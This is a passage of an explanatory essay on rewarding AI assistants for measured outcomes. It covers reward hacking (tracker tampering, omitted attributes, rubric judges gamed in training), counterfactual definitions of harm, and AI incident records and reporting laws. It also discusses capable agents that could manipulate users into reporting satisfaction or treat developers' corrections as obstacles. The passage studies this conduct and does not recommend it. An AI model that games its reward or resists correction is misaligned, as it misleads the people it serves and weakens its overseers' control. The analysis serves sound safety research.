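The trial also showed that one of the researchers' forecasts was wrong. They had added news mainly to improve people's knowledge of current events, but it had no detectable effect on that knowledge. The new methods reduced time use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The increase was unexpected because people often assume that platforms already rank posts in the way that keeps users longest.

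Developers could test assistants on outcomes in the same way, comparing a few finished systems rather than scoring every reply. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's original call for entries, put the cost of testing one ranking method at about $50,000. A developer could train two assistants with different reward models, randomly assign people with insomnia to one or the other, and keep the assistant whose users report less severe insomnia after six weeks.

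## What goes wrong when an outcome measure becomes the target?

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It still applies when a system is rewarded for outcomes, and it applies to instrument readings as well as opinions, because a physical reading is still a proxy for what matters. A step counter records jolts, which people take as a sign of walking, and they take walking as a sign of fitness. A system optimised to raise the count can produce jolts without walking, or walking that doesn't improve fitness.

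For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggested a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replied that a capable system could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to make them sleep longer, or force them to exercise without end.

### A fitness score

Suppose the reward is one point for every 1,000 recorded steps and one for every hour of recorded sleep, minus one for every 10 beats per minute that resting heart rate is above 60. A paint shaker that registers 100 steps a minute on the tracker would add 48,000 steps, or 48 points, in eight hours.

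| What happens | Recorded steps | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user goes for a long walk | 9,000 | 7 | 65 | 15.5 |
| The user sits at home while the shaker runs | 48,000 | 7 | 70 | 54 |
| The user walks all day on an injured knee | 30,000 | 7 | 60 | 37 |

The shaken tracker scores much better than the honest walker. If the designers cap the count at 10,000 steps a day, the scores become 15.5, 16 and 17, and the honest walker still comes last.

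The shaker is an example of tampering, in which the system changes the reading without changing the world as intended. The injured knee is an example of omission, because the 30,000 steps were real and correctly counted, but the score leaves out the knee. These problems need different fixes. A tracker that could detect a human pulse would stop the shaker but wouldn't protect the knee, and adding a question about pain would help protect the knee but not prevent shaking.

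### What happens to the things a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of omission, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and a robot's score covers only some of them. The person always wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. With starting values chosen for illustration, optimisation could go like this:

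| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because the system started with too little revenue and engagement, but it ends below its starting value. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show this decline.

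Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed score that omits an attribute eventually does this kind of damage, given three conditions. The robot must optimise its score as far as possible. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. And some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, since the size of the loss depends on how low that attribute can go. An assistant that suggests a bedtime and then stops doesn't come close to meeting the first condition, so the theorem is a reason to worry about sustained optimisation, but it doesn't show that every sleep app will do this damage.

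### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however the system improves its score. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here *J*<sub>1</sub> and *J*<sub>2</sub> are the average totals under the two rewards. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the kitchen alone is never worth more to the owner than a room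 the proxy rewards.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. On average, the second robot has a lower proxy score, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general in the finite environments they study. If a system can choose among all ways of behaving, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same value.

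If the system has only a finite list of possible behaviours, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward, still distinguishes between behaviours and can't be gamed. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if only behaviour that no training process would find raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy makes the system score lower on the true reward than it did at the start. A sleep assistant trained on tracker minutes would fail that test only if its users slept worse than users of the untrained version.

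The harm also depends on how capable the system is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes. They argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing such a reward tends to cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Their companion paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), interprets catastrophe as undoing benefits of past human activity. Random behaviour is safe in their model because causing such damage, for example by wrecking a power grid, takes skill. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

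### Overoptimisation in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a proxy fails as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

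One of their methods generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The distance *d* between the resulting behaviour and the original grows with *n*, and the gold score *R* follows a simple curve:

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}, \qquad R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.90, and keeping the best of 1,400 gives 1.25. Keeping the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16, because by then searching further mostly turns up answers that the proxy overrates. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, but it followed a different formula. The gold score was itself a model of human preferences, so the experiment shows that one verdict can diverge from another but doesn't show whether verdicts diverge from outcomes.

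More recent work has added the amount of data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is how far training may move the system from its starting behaviour (*d*² in the notation above). Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 11%, if we ignore the constants. That is discouraging for training on outcomes, which cost far more to collect than ratings.

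Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found both omission and a failure much like tampering when a judge model scored answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With a weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The system was learning to trigger the judge's mistakes, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

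Using a stronger judge didn't fix the problem of qualities missing from the criteria. Models that judged with the criteria ranked the trained system above the original, but models that judged without them ranked it lower. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison models are not ground truth either.

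### The signal and the world

Better sensors make tampering harder, but they don't make a system aim for the outcome the sensors measure. Suppose a user's sleep and his tracker's reading always improve together during training. A system that has learned to improve his sleep then earns the same rewards as one that has learned to improve the reading, so developers can't tell from the rewards which one they have built. The difference appears only when the system finds a way to improve either the sleep or the reading alone.

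John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that it is hard even to say what the system should aim for. People value the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. A man who wants his daughter to be happy wants more than to believe that she is. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They rank one world low because they notice mass graves in a news photograph, and the AI concludes that they want killings kept out of the news.

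According to Wentworth, what people value depends on latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. A person's idea of a friend, a tree or a good night's rest is part of their own picture of the world. To serve that person, an AI has to find what the idea refers to in reality, and that may not exist. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example, just as Tegmark's machine was told to save souls. Wentworth thinks some ideas clearly have a real counterpart, since even an alien could notice that trees form a recurring pattern and that examining one tells you about others. Rest after sleep is probably more like trees than ghosts, but nobody knows how to write what a person means by "rested" into a reward.

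This difficulty helps constructivists less than it might seem to because, as Wentworth points out, an estimate can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about.

A reward signal also doesn't determine which goals a system ends up with. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their learned values override the strong reward they would get from taking it. A trained system might likewise learn to value its user's health and not tamper with the tracker, but Byrnes sees no reason to expect this by default from the agents Silver and Sutton describe.

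### Can feedback correct the reward?

Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback would keep adjusting the reward, and so "identify and correct any misalignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked for as many as possible. He says that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research.

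Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this answer some formal support. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality were right to reward at the start, when both were scarce. At the midpoint all four attributes matter equally, and a designer who stopped there would keep the utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates guarantee improvement up to such a point if the score always covers the attributes that currently matter most, the robot never destroys one attribute without gaining in another, and the world changes slowly compared with the updates. The robot must also not interfere with the person's ability to change its score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a related theorem that the best behaviour under the repaired reward never scores lower on the true reward than a reference behaviour does.

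However, the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can see the whole state of the world, unlike real users. The customer, for example, never learned that a cheaper dishwasher would have suited her. Feedback corrects the harms that people notice and can trace to the system.

Byrnes's main objection is that feedback is one more signal a system can game. A system rewarded for satisfied users could pressure or manipulate them into saying they are satisfied. He argues that adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. He agrees that switching a system off, editing its reward and trying again works well today and will for a while, but he expects this to fail once a system can plan well enough to treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle.

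Much of this disagreement is about which systems are meant. Byrnes is writing about future agents that learn almost everything from reinforcement, and he accepts that current language models, which get most of their behaviour from human text, are usually as friendly as they seem. The conditions for useful feedback are much easier to meet for an assistant that only sends text and that its makers can withdraw than for an agent that controls money, devices and copies of itself.

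### Do outcomes fail less than verdicts?

The best evidence for checking against the world comes from tasks where a program can check the result exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes models trained against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact one scored every attempt. In every repeated run, models trained against one of the flawed checkers earned less true reward than models trained on the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), ranks learned judges below checks that a program can execute, citing work in which agreement with the truth falls sharply once a reward is no longer mechanically verifiable. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), however, shows that realistic errors in checkers for mathematics and code let an optimiser collect high rewards for incorrect work.

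A measure of welfare is never as exact as a correct program check, so these results don't settle the matter for helpfulness. A formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to compare the two kinds of error. It treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Hacking occurs when training raises the bias *B* while true quality stays level or falls. Noise does less damage. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, optimising the score still raises quality, but by less than the score rises. If noise makes up half the variance in the score, quality rises half as much as the score.

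Outcome measures such as sleep scores are very noisy, but a chatbot has little control over their bias because it can't tamper with the user's sleep tracker. It has much more control over a judge's verdict, because the judge reads every word it writes. This is a reason to expect outcome measures to fail less than verdicts when the system can only talk. The advantage shrinks if the outcome is a self-report that the chatbot can influence, and it may vanish for an agent with access to the tracker's software.

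### Auditing instead of rewarding

Developers could also keep outcome measures out of training and use them only to check finished systems, as in a six-week comparison of two sleep assistants. A system cannot learn to exploit a measure that never affects its reward. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward from the weak judge was still at or near its highest when training ended. But quality as measured by HealthBench, a medical test not used in training, had peaked at step 200, and a quarter of the improvement was gone by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern, with an independent quality score on research questions falling 22 points from its peak while the training score kept improving. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only in a controlled setting and validating the result before release.

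An audit loses some of its independence each time developers act on it. Choosing the better of two assistants is very weak optimisation, with a *d*² of about 0.2 in Gao's formula, compared with 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000. The comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues applied the formula to single answers. But a company that revises its assistant until it passes is training on the audit by hand. Byrnes expects warning signs to disappear in this way, as developers remove the visible symptom and believe they have solved the problem.

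Keeping outcomes out of the reward also gives up the benefit Silver and Sutton most wanted from them, the discovery of good strategies that raters don't appreciate, such as advising people who sleep badly to spend less time in bed. An audit could show that an assistant's users sleep badly, but not that this advice would have helped them, because an audit can only compare assistants that already exist.

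## Can harm be read off from outcomes?

An audit can count bad outcomes, such as road accidents among people who used a sleep assistant. It is harder to tell how much harm the assistant did. Suppose a man follows its advice to spend less time in bed, and two weeks later he falls asleep at the wheel and dies. His death is a physical event, whatever anyone thinks of the advice. But he was already sleeping badly and might have crashed anyway. Saying that the assistant harmed him means comparing what happened with a baseline.

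### Worse than what?

The most common philosophical account, counterfactual harm, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The standard wording, given by Carlson (2018), is that an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it.

A rival view compares a person's condition with how it was before the event. Rabenberg notes in *Harm* that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of this view in 1990 and later rejected it. The comparison could also be with a default the person is owed, such as the result of competent treatment.

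These baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same people. Suppose Anna and Ben both use the sleep assistant and end up with an insomnia severity of 14 on the 28-point scale, where higher is worse.

| | Before | Now | Without the assistant | With competent therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Ben | 12 | 14 | 17 | 10 |

Anna was recovering, but would have recovered further without the assistant. Ben's insomnia was getting worse, and the assistant slowed the decline. If harm means being worse off than before, the assistant harmed only Ben, which is an awkward result because he would have declined faster without it. If harm means being worse off than without the assistant, it harmed only Anna. If both were owed competent therapy, it harmed both.

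The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines harm without comparisons, as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. We may be able to use this definition to identify which conditions are bad, but we would still have to show that the assistant caused them, which usually means asking what would have happened without it.

### Golf clubs and a cannonball

The counterfactual definition of harm has well-known counterexamples. In one, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the definition implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say Batman only failed to benefit him. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, calls this one of the most serious challenges to the view. The same problem arises when an assistant refuses to discuss insomnia. The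 user would have slept better with an answer, but it isn't obvious that the refusal harmed them.

In the other, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off and, by the definition, did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption. It matters for assistants because people can often find the same information elsewhere. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of sleeping pills, and the user would have found the same dose on a forum ten minutes later, the chatbot did no counterfactual harm. In its constitution, Anthropic asks its model to consider whether information is freely available, which is sensible when deciding how much a refusal would achieve but less convincing as a defence after the user has taken the pills.

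The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such cases that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to repair the notion instead, because a machine needs an explicit definition. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the baseline in a default action. In its simplest form, their measure of harm is

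$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\;\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

Here *a* is what the system did, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *U* how good an outcome is for the person. The default action is *ā*, and *y*\* is an outcome it might have produced. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the driver would have had a 60% chance of surviving without the assistant's advice, the harm is 0.6.

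If the default is to keep the golf clubs, keeping them counts as harmless. If Robin had paid for the clubs in a shop, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues leave some causal paths out of the comparison. A thief who robs a man just before another thief would have done so still harms him, because the calculation leaves out her effect on the other thief.

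Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being as the baseline. An event harms someone if he ends up below that level and the event caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test for causation can hold some actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. They accept that people will disagree about defaults. A waiter who gets no tip falls below what he could expect in America, but not in a country without tipping.

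Each group has described cases that challenge the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. By the definition of Richens and colleagues, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the default here should be no treatment. They describe a drowning soldier whose officer doesn't try to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, so the officer harmed the soldier by the definition of Beckers and colleagues. In both cases, someone has to choose what to compare the outcome with before applying the definition.

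Richens and colleagues also argue that outcomes alone are not enough to train a system to avoid harm. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it. These are 10% of all patients, if the people it kills were as likely as anyone else to survive untreated. Rewarding a system only for survival would not teach it to prefer the safer treatment.

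Adding a penalty for deaths after the lethal treatment would work here, but Richens and colleagues prove that such fixes are unreliable. Under fairly mild conditions, any reward based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment. This applies to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, if we accept the definition of harm. The remedy is a causal model that predicts what would have happened under the default action, but data alone may not be enough to build one.

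### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose researchers randomly assign a very large number of people to use an assistant or go without, everyone complies, and nobody drops out. 10% fare badly without the assistant and 8% with it. The assistant reduces bad outcomes on average, but the trial doesn't show how many people the assistant harmed, because each person was in only one group.

Let *h* be the share of people who would fare badly only with the assistant, *b* the share who would fare badly only without it, and *n* the share who would fare badly either way. The trial gives two equations:

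$$h + n = 0.08, \qquad b + n = 0.10$$

There are three unknowns, so the equations don't determine *h*. Subtracting one from the other shows that *b* is always 2 percentage points larger than *h*. Since *n* can be anything from 0 to 0.08, *h* can also be anything from 0 to 0.08. Here are the two extremes for 1,000 people:

| How they would fare | If the assistant harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
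|---|---|---|
| Badly either way | 80 | 0 |
| Badly only with the assistant | 0 | 80 |
| Badly only without it | 20 | 100 |
| Well either way | 900 | 820 |

In both columns, 80 people fare badly with the assistant and 100 without it, so the trial results would be identical, even with more participants.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If a share *p*<sub>1</sub> fares badly with the assistant and *p*<sub>0</sub> without it, then

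$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

The upper limit holds because anyone the assistant harms must fare badly with it and well without it. The lower limit is the net increase in bad outcomes, since that increase must come from people the assistant harmed. A trial can therefore prove that an assistant harms some people only if its users do worse on average than people without it. If 12% had fared badly with the assistant and 10% without it, the assistant would have harmed at least 2%.

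*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) shows that data on what people choose for themselves can narrow the possible range for the share of people a treatment harms. In its invented example, a trial finds that 49% of men survive a disease if they get a drug and 21% survive if they don't. The trial alone allows the share harmed to be anywhere from 0% to 21%. A survey then finds that 70% of men survive when they are free to choose whether to take the drug. The other 30% include all the men who would die either way, so those men make up at most 30%. But 51% die when everyone gets the drug, so at least 21% must die only because of it. Since 21% is also the upper limit, the share harmed is exactly 21%. For women, the trial results are the same, but a different survey result shows that the share harmed is zero.

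This works only if the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think that almost never happens. They cite an arthritis trial with two parts that were nearly identical in design. Patients in one part still differed in important ways from those in the other at the start, and patients who took the same drug had different results in the two parts.

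### Should the share harmed guide decisions?

Mueller and Pearl think the number of people a drug harms matters to anyone deciding whether to take it. They imagine a trial of a pain-relieving drug in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Someone in mild pain would happily take it in the first case and might well refuse it in the second.

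Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". In the example, the drug saves 49% of the men and kills 21%. A doctor who counts each death caused by the drug as three times as bad as a death it prevents would compare 0.49 with 3 × 0.21 = 0.63 and withhold the drug. Only 21% of the men would then survive, instead of the 49% who would survive with it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that decision could be ethical.

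Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the same point about deaths in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, though they say they promote neither approach. They add that nobody could check such a policy directly, since a patient almost never learns which group he belonged to. They contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist harm", which means giving someone a treatment that leads to worse results on average for people with the same known characteristics. If a trial shows that lorry drivers have more accidents when an assistant tells them to spend less time in bed, giving a lorry driver that advice is interventionist harm, even if he arrives safely. A trial can establish this harm without anyone knowing what would have happened to a particular driver.

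*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues, on the other side, that preferences which give extra weight to harm can be coherent, and that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. That answers the charge of incoherence, but the extra deaths and the uncertainty about the number of people harmed remain. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) applies a rule like that of Richens and colleagues to the same figures of 49% and 21%. The rule approves a treatment if its average benefit exceeds the share harmed multiplied by a penalty. With a penalty of 2, the share harmed would have to be below 14%, but the trial alone is consistent with any share up to 21%. The paper settles the case only by adding an assumption about how people respond.

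The assistant in the perfect trial has this problem even at a penalty of 1. Its average benefit is 2 percentage points, so the rule approves it if it harms 1% of users and rejects it if it harms 3%, and the trial results are consistent with both. Withdrawing it would mean 20,000 more bad outcomes for every million users. That seems too many to accept in order to avoid harms that nobody can count, so the average is the better guide to whether to release the assistant at all.

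But if a large share of people are harmed, that is a good reason to find out who they are, as Mueller and Pearl also recommend. In their example, a man's own preference is enough to identify whether the drug would harm him. Dawid and Senn work out that men who want the drug always die without it, and men who don't want it always die with it. A doctor who asked the men and followed their preferences would save 70% of them, with no harm to weigh against the benefit. A developer who learned that the harm fell on people who drive for a living could likewise stop giving them the advice. In a 2024 rejoinder to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud report that the two ways of analysing harm always agree on whether it is present, so supporters of either would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

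### How much is fact and how much is baseline?

Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting its owner, Bob, who is slightly injured. Carrying straight on would have injured him much more badly. If that was the only alternative, their definition still allows that the car harmed Bob, because he ended up below the default of being uninjured, but it doesn't count this as "strict harm", because the alternative was worse. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

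Tests of Bob's reactions would be evidence on the factual question of whether he could have swerved in time. But whether the car should have been able to alert him depends partly on what its makers owed him. Crash data could show how much harm each policy would cause, but no crash data could settle what the makers owed him.

Claims about individuals may have a weaker factual basis than claims about groups. Dawid and Senn doubt that there is always a truth about what would have happened to a particular patient, unless the world is fully deterministic. If they are right, the claim "the assistant harmed this driver" may be neither true nor false, even after we have chosen a baseline. The claim "drivers who get this advice have more accidents than drivers who don't" avoids the problem because it compares two groups that both exist.

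The need for a baseline doesn't make harm a matter of opinion. Richens and colleagues point out that a drug's effectiveness can only be stated relative to some comparison, and people don't usually conclude from this that drug trials measure only agreement. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that claims about harm are only comparisons of this kind, while Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the ordinary view that an act can simply harm someone. On either view, people can all be wrong about the result once they have specified the comparison.

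Suppose the perfect trial had a third group, who received a leaflet written by sleep clinicians, and only 5% of them had bad outcomes. Compared with no help, the assistant prevents two bad outcomes per 100 people and may harm nobody. Compared with the leaflet, it causes three more per 100, so it must harm at least 3% of its users. Researchers could check both results by repeating the trial, but no trial could show whether the company owed its users something as good as the leaflet.

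## What do records of harm from AI contain?

Trials with a comparison group are rare for AI products, so most evidence that these products harm people comes from individual cases. A harm record is a documented case in which somebody reports that an AI system contributed to harm. These records come from public databases, court filings, developers and doctors' notes, each with its own criteria for inclusion.

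### Public databases

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database. Aviation and nuclear power had become safer by systematically recording their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes.

A case enters the AI Incident Database when somebody submits a published source, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor checks that the source describes a specific event in which an AI system played a part and somebody was harmed or nearly harmed. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors usually have to make this counterfactual comparison from press reports.

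In the guide's examples, a scam that uses a clone of a relative's voice counts as near harm if a bank employee stops the victim from sending money, because someone outside the system prevented the loss. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it. A robot's shutdown after it detects its own abnormal movement usually doesn't count either, so the database is a poor source of cases in which a safeguard worked.

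Editors compare each entry with its source and search for earlier entries about the same event, but they don't investigate whether the source is right. An entry needs only one source that supports the essential facts. If a claim is unproven, the editors add "reportedly" or "allegedly" to the title.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents. By the end of July 2026, the database's entry numbers had reached 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Editors retire the number of any entry that duplicates another, so the highest number isn't an exact total.

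The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection with far less human involvement. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards groups that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. It then classifies each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. A third model reads three of the articles and writes the title, the summary and details such as severity. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims.

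At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The hazards included two that had harmed no one: a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse, and Nvidia and SpaceX's announcement of a data centre in orbit.

The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project about the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can now propose an entry through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and the project reviews each proposal against its user guide. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, so a public backlash over a company's secrecy about its system could qualify even if nobody had shown that the system did harm.

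### Court filings

Lawsuits can provide detail that news reports lack, because the parties have access to private documents. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint, which drew on his conversations with ChatGPT, alleged that the chatbot had mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts before he ever used it. These statements could all be true, since each side chose the facts that helped its case.

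A court can test such claims with expert witnesses and cross-examination, which no incident database does. But many cases end before that happens. Character.AI settled a suit over another teenager's suicide, and a settlement usually doesn't determine whether the product caused the death. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep calling the wrongdoing alleged when a company settles without admitting it.

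### What developers disclose

Developers know more about their products' failures than anyone else, but legal risk discourages them from writing those failures down. McGregor points out that a frank internal account could become evidence against the company in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while plaintiffs in roughly two thousand similar suits awaited the result. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

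OpenAI nonetheless published some figures in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these are roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the estimates considerably.

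Unlike the incident databases, OpenAI could state how many users its cases came from, but its figures cover what people typed, not what happened to them afterwards. Some users may have been planning suicide before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have called a friend or a doctor because of its reply. OpenAI reported that an updated model gave the desired kind of response in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77%, but this result is also a judgment, made by an automated evaluation of the replies.

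### Psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and his colleagues searched the medical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, for example by reinforcing delusions. Other patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as to understand their symptoms.

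These notes are better evidence than a news report in one respect, because clinicians treating the patients wrote them. But they don't provide a rate of harm. Clinicians had no routine reason to ask about chatbots, so they probably missed cases, and the notes don't show how many of the 54,000 patients used one. It is also unclear which came first. A chatbot that agrees with everything may strengthen a delusion, but someone becoming delusional may also spend more time talking to a chatbot.

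### What companies must report

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some developers to report incidents to public authorities. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which it defines as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the definition in full.

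California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. These include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its parameters. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify if it materially raises such a risk. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar.

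| Law | Applies from | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
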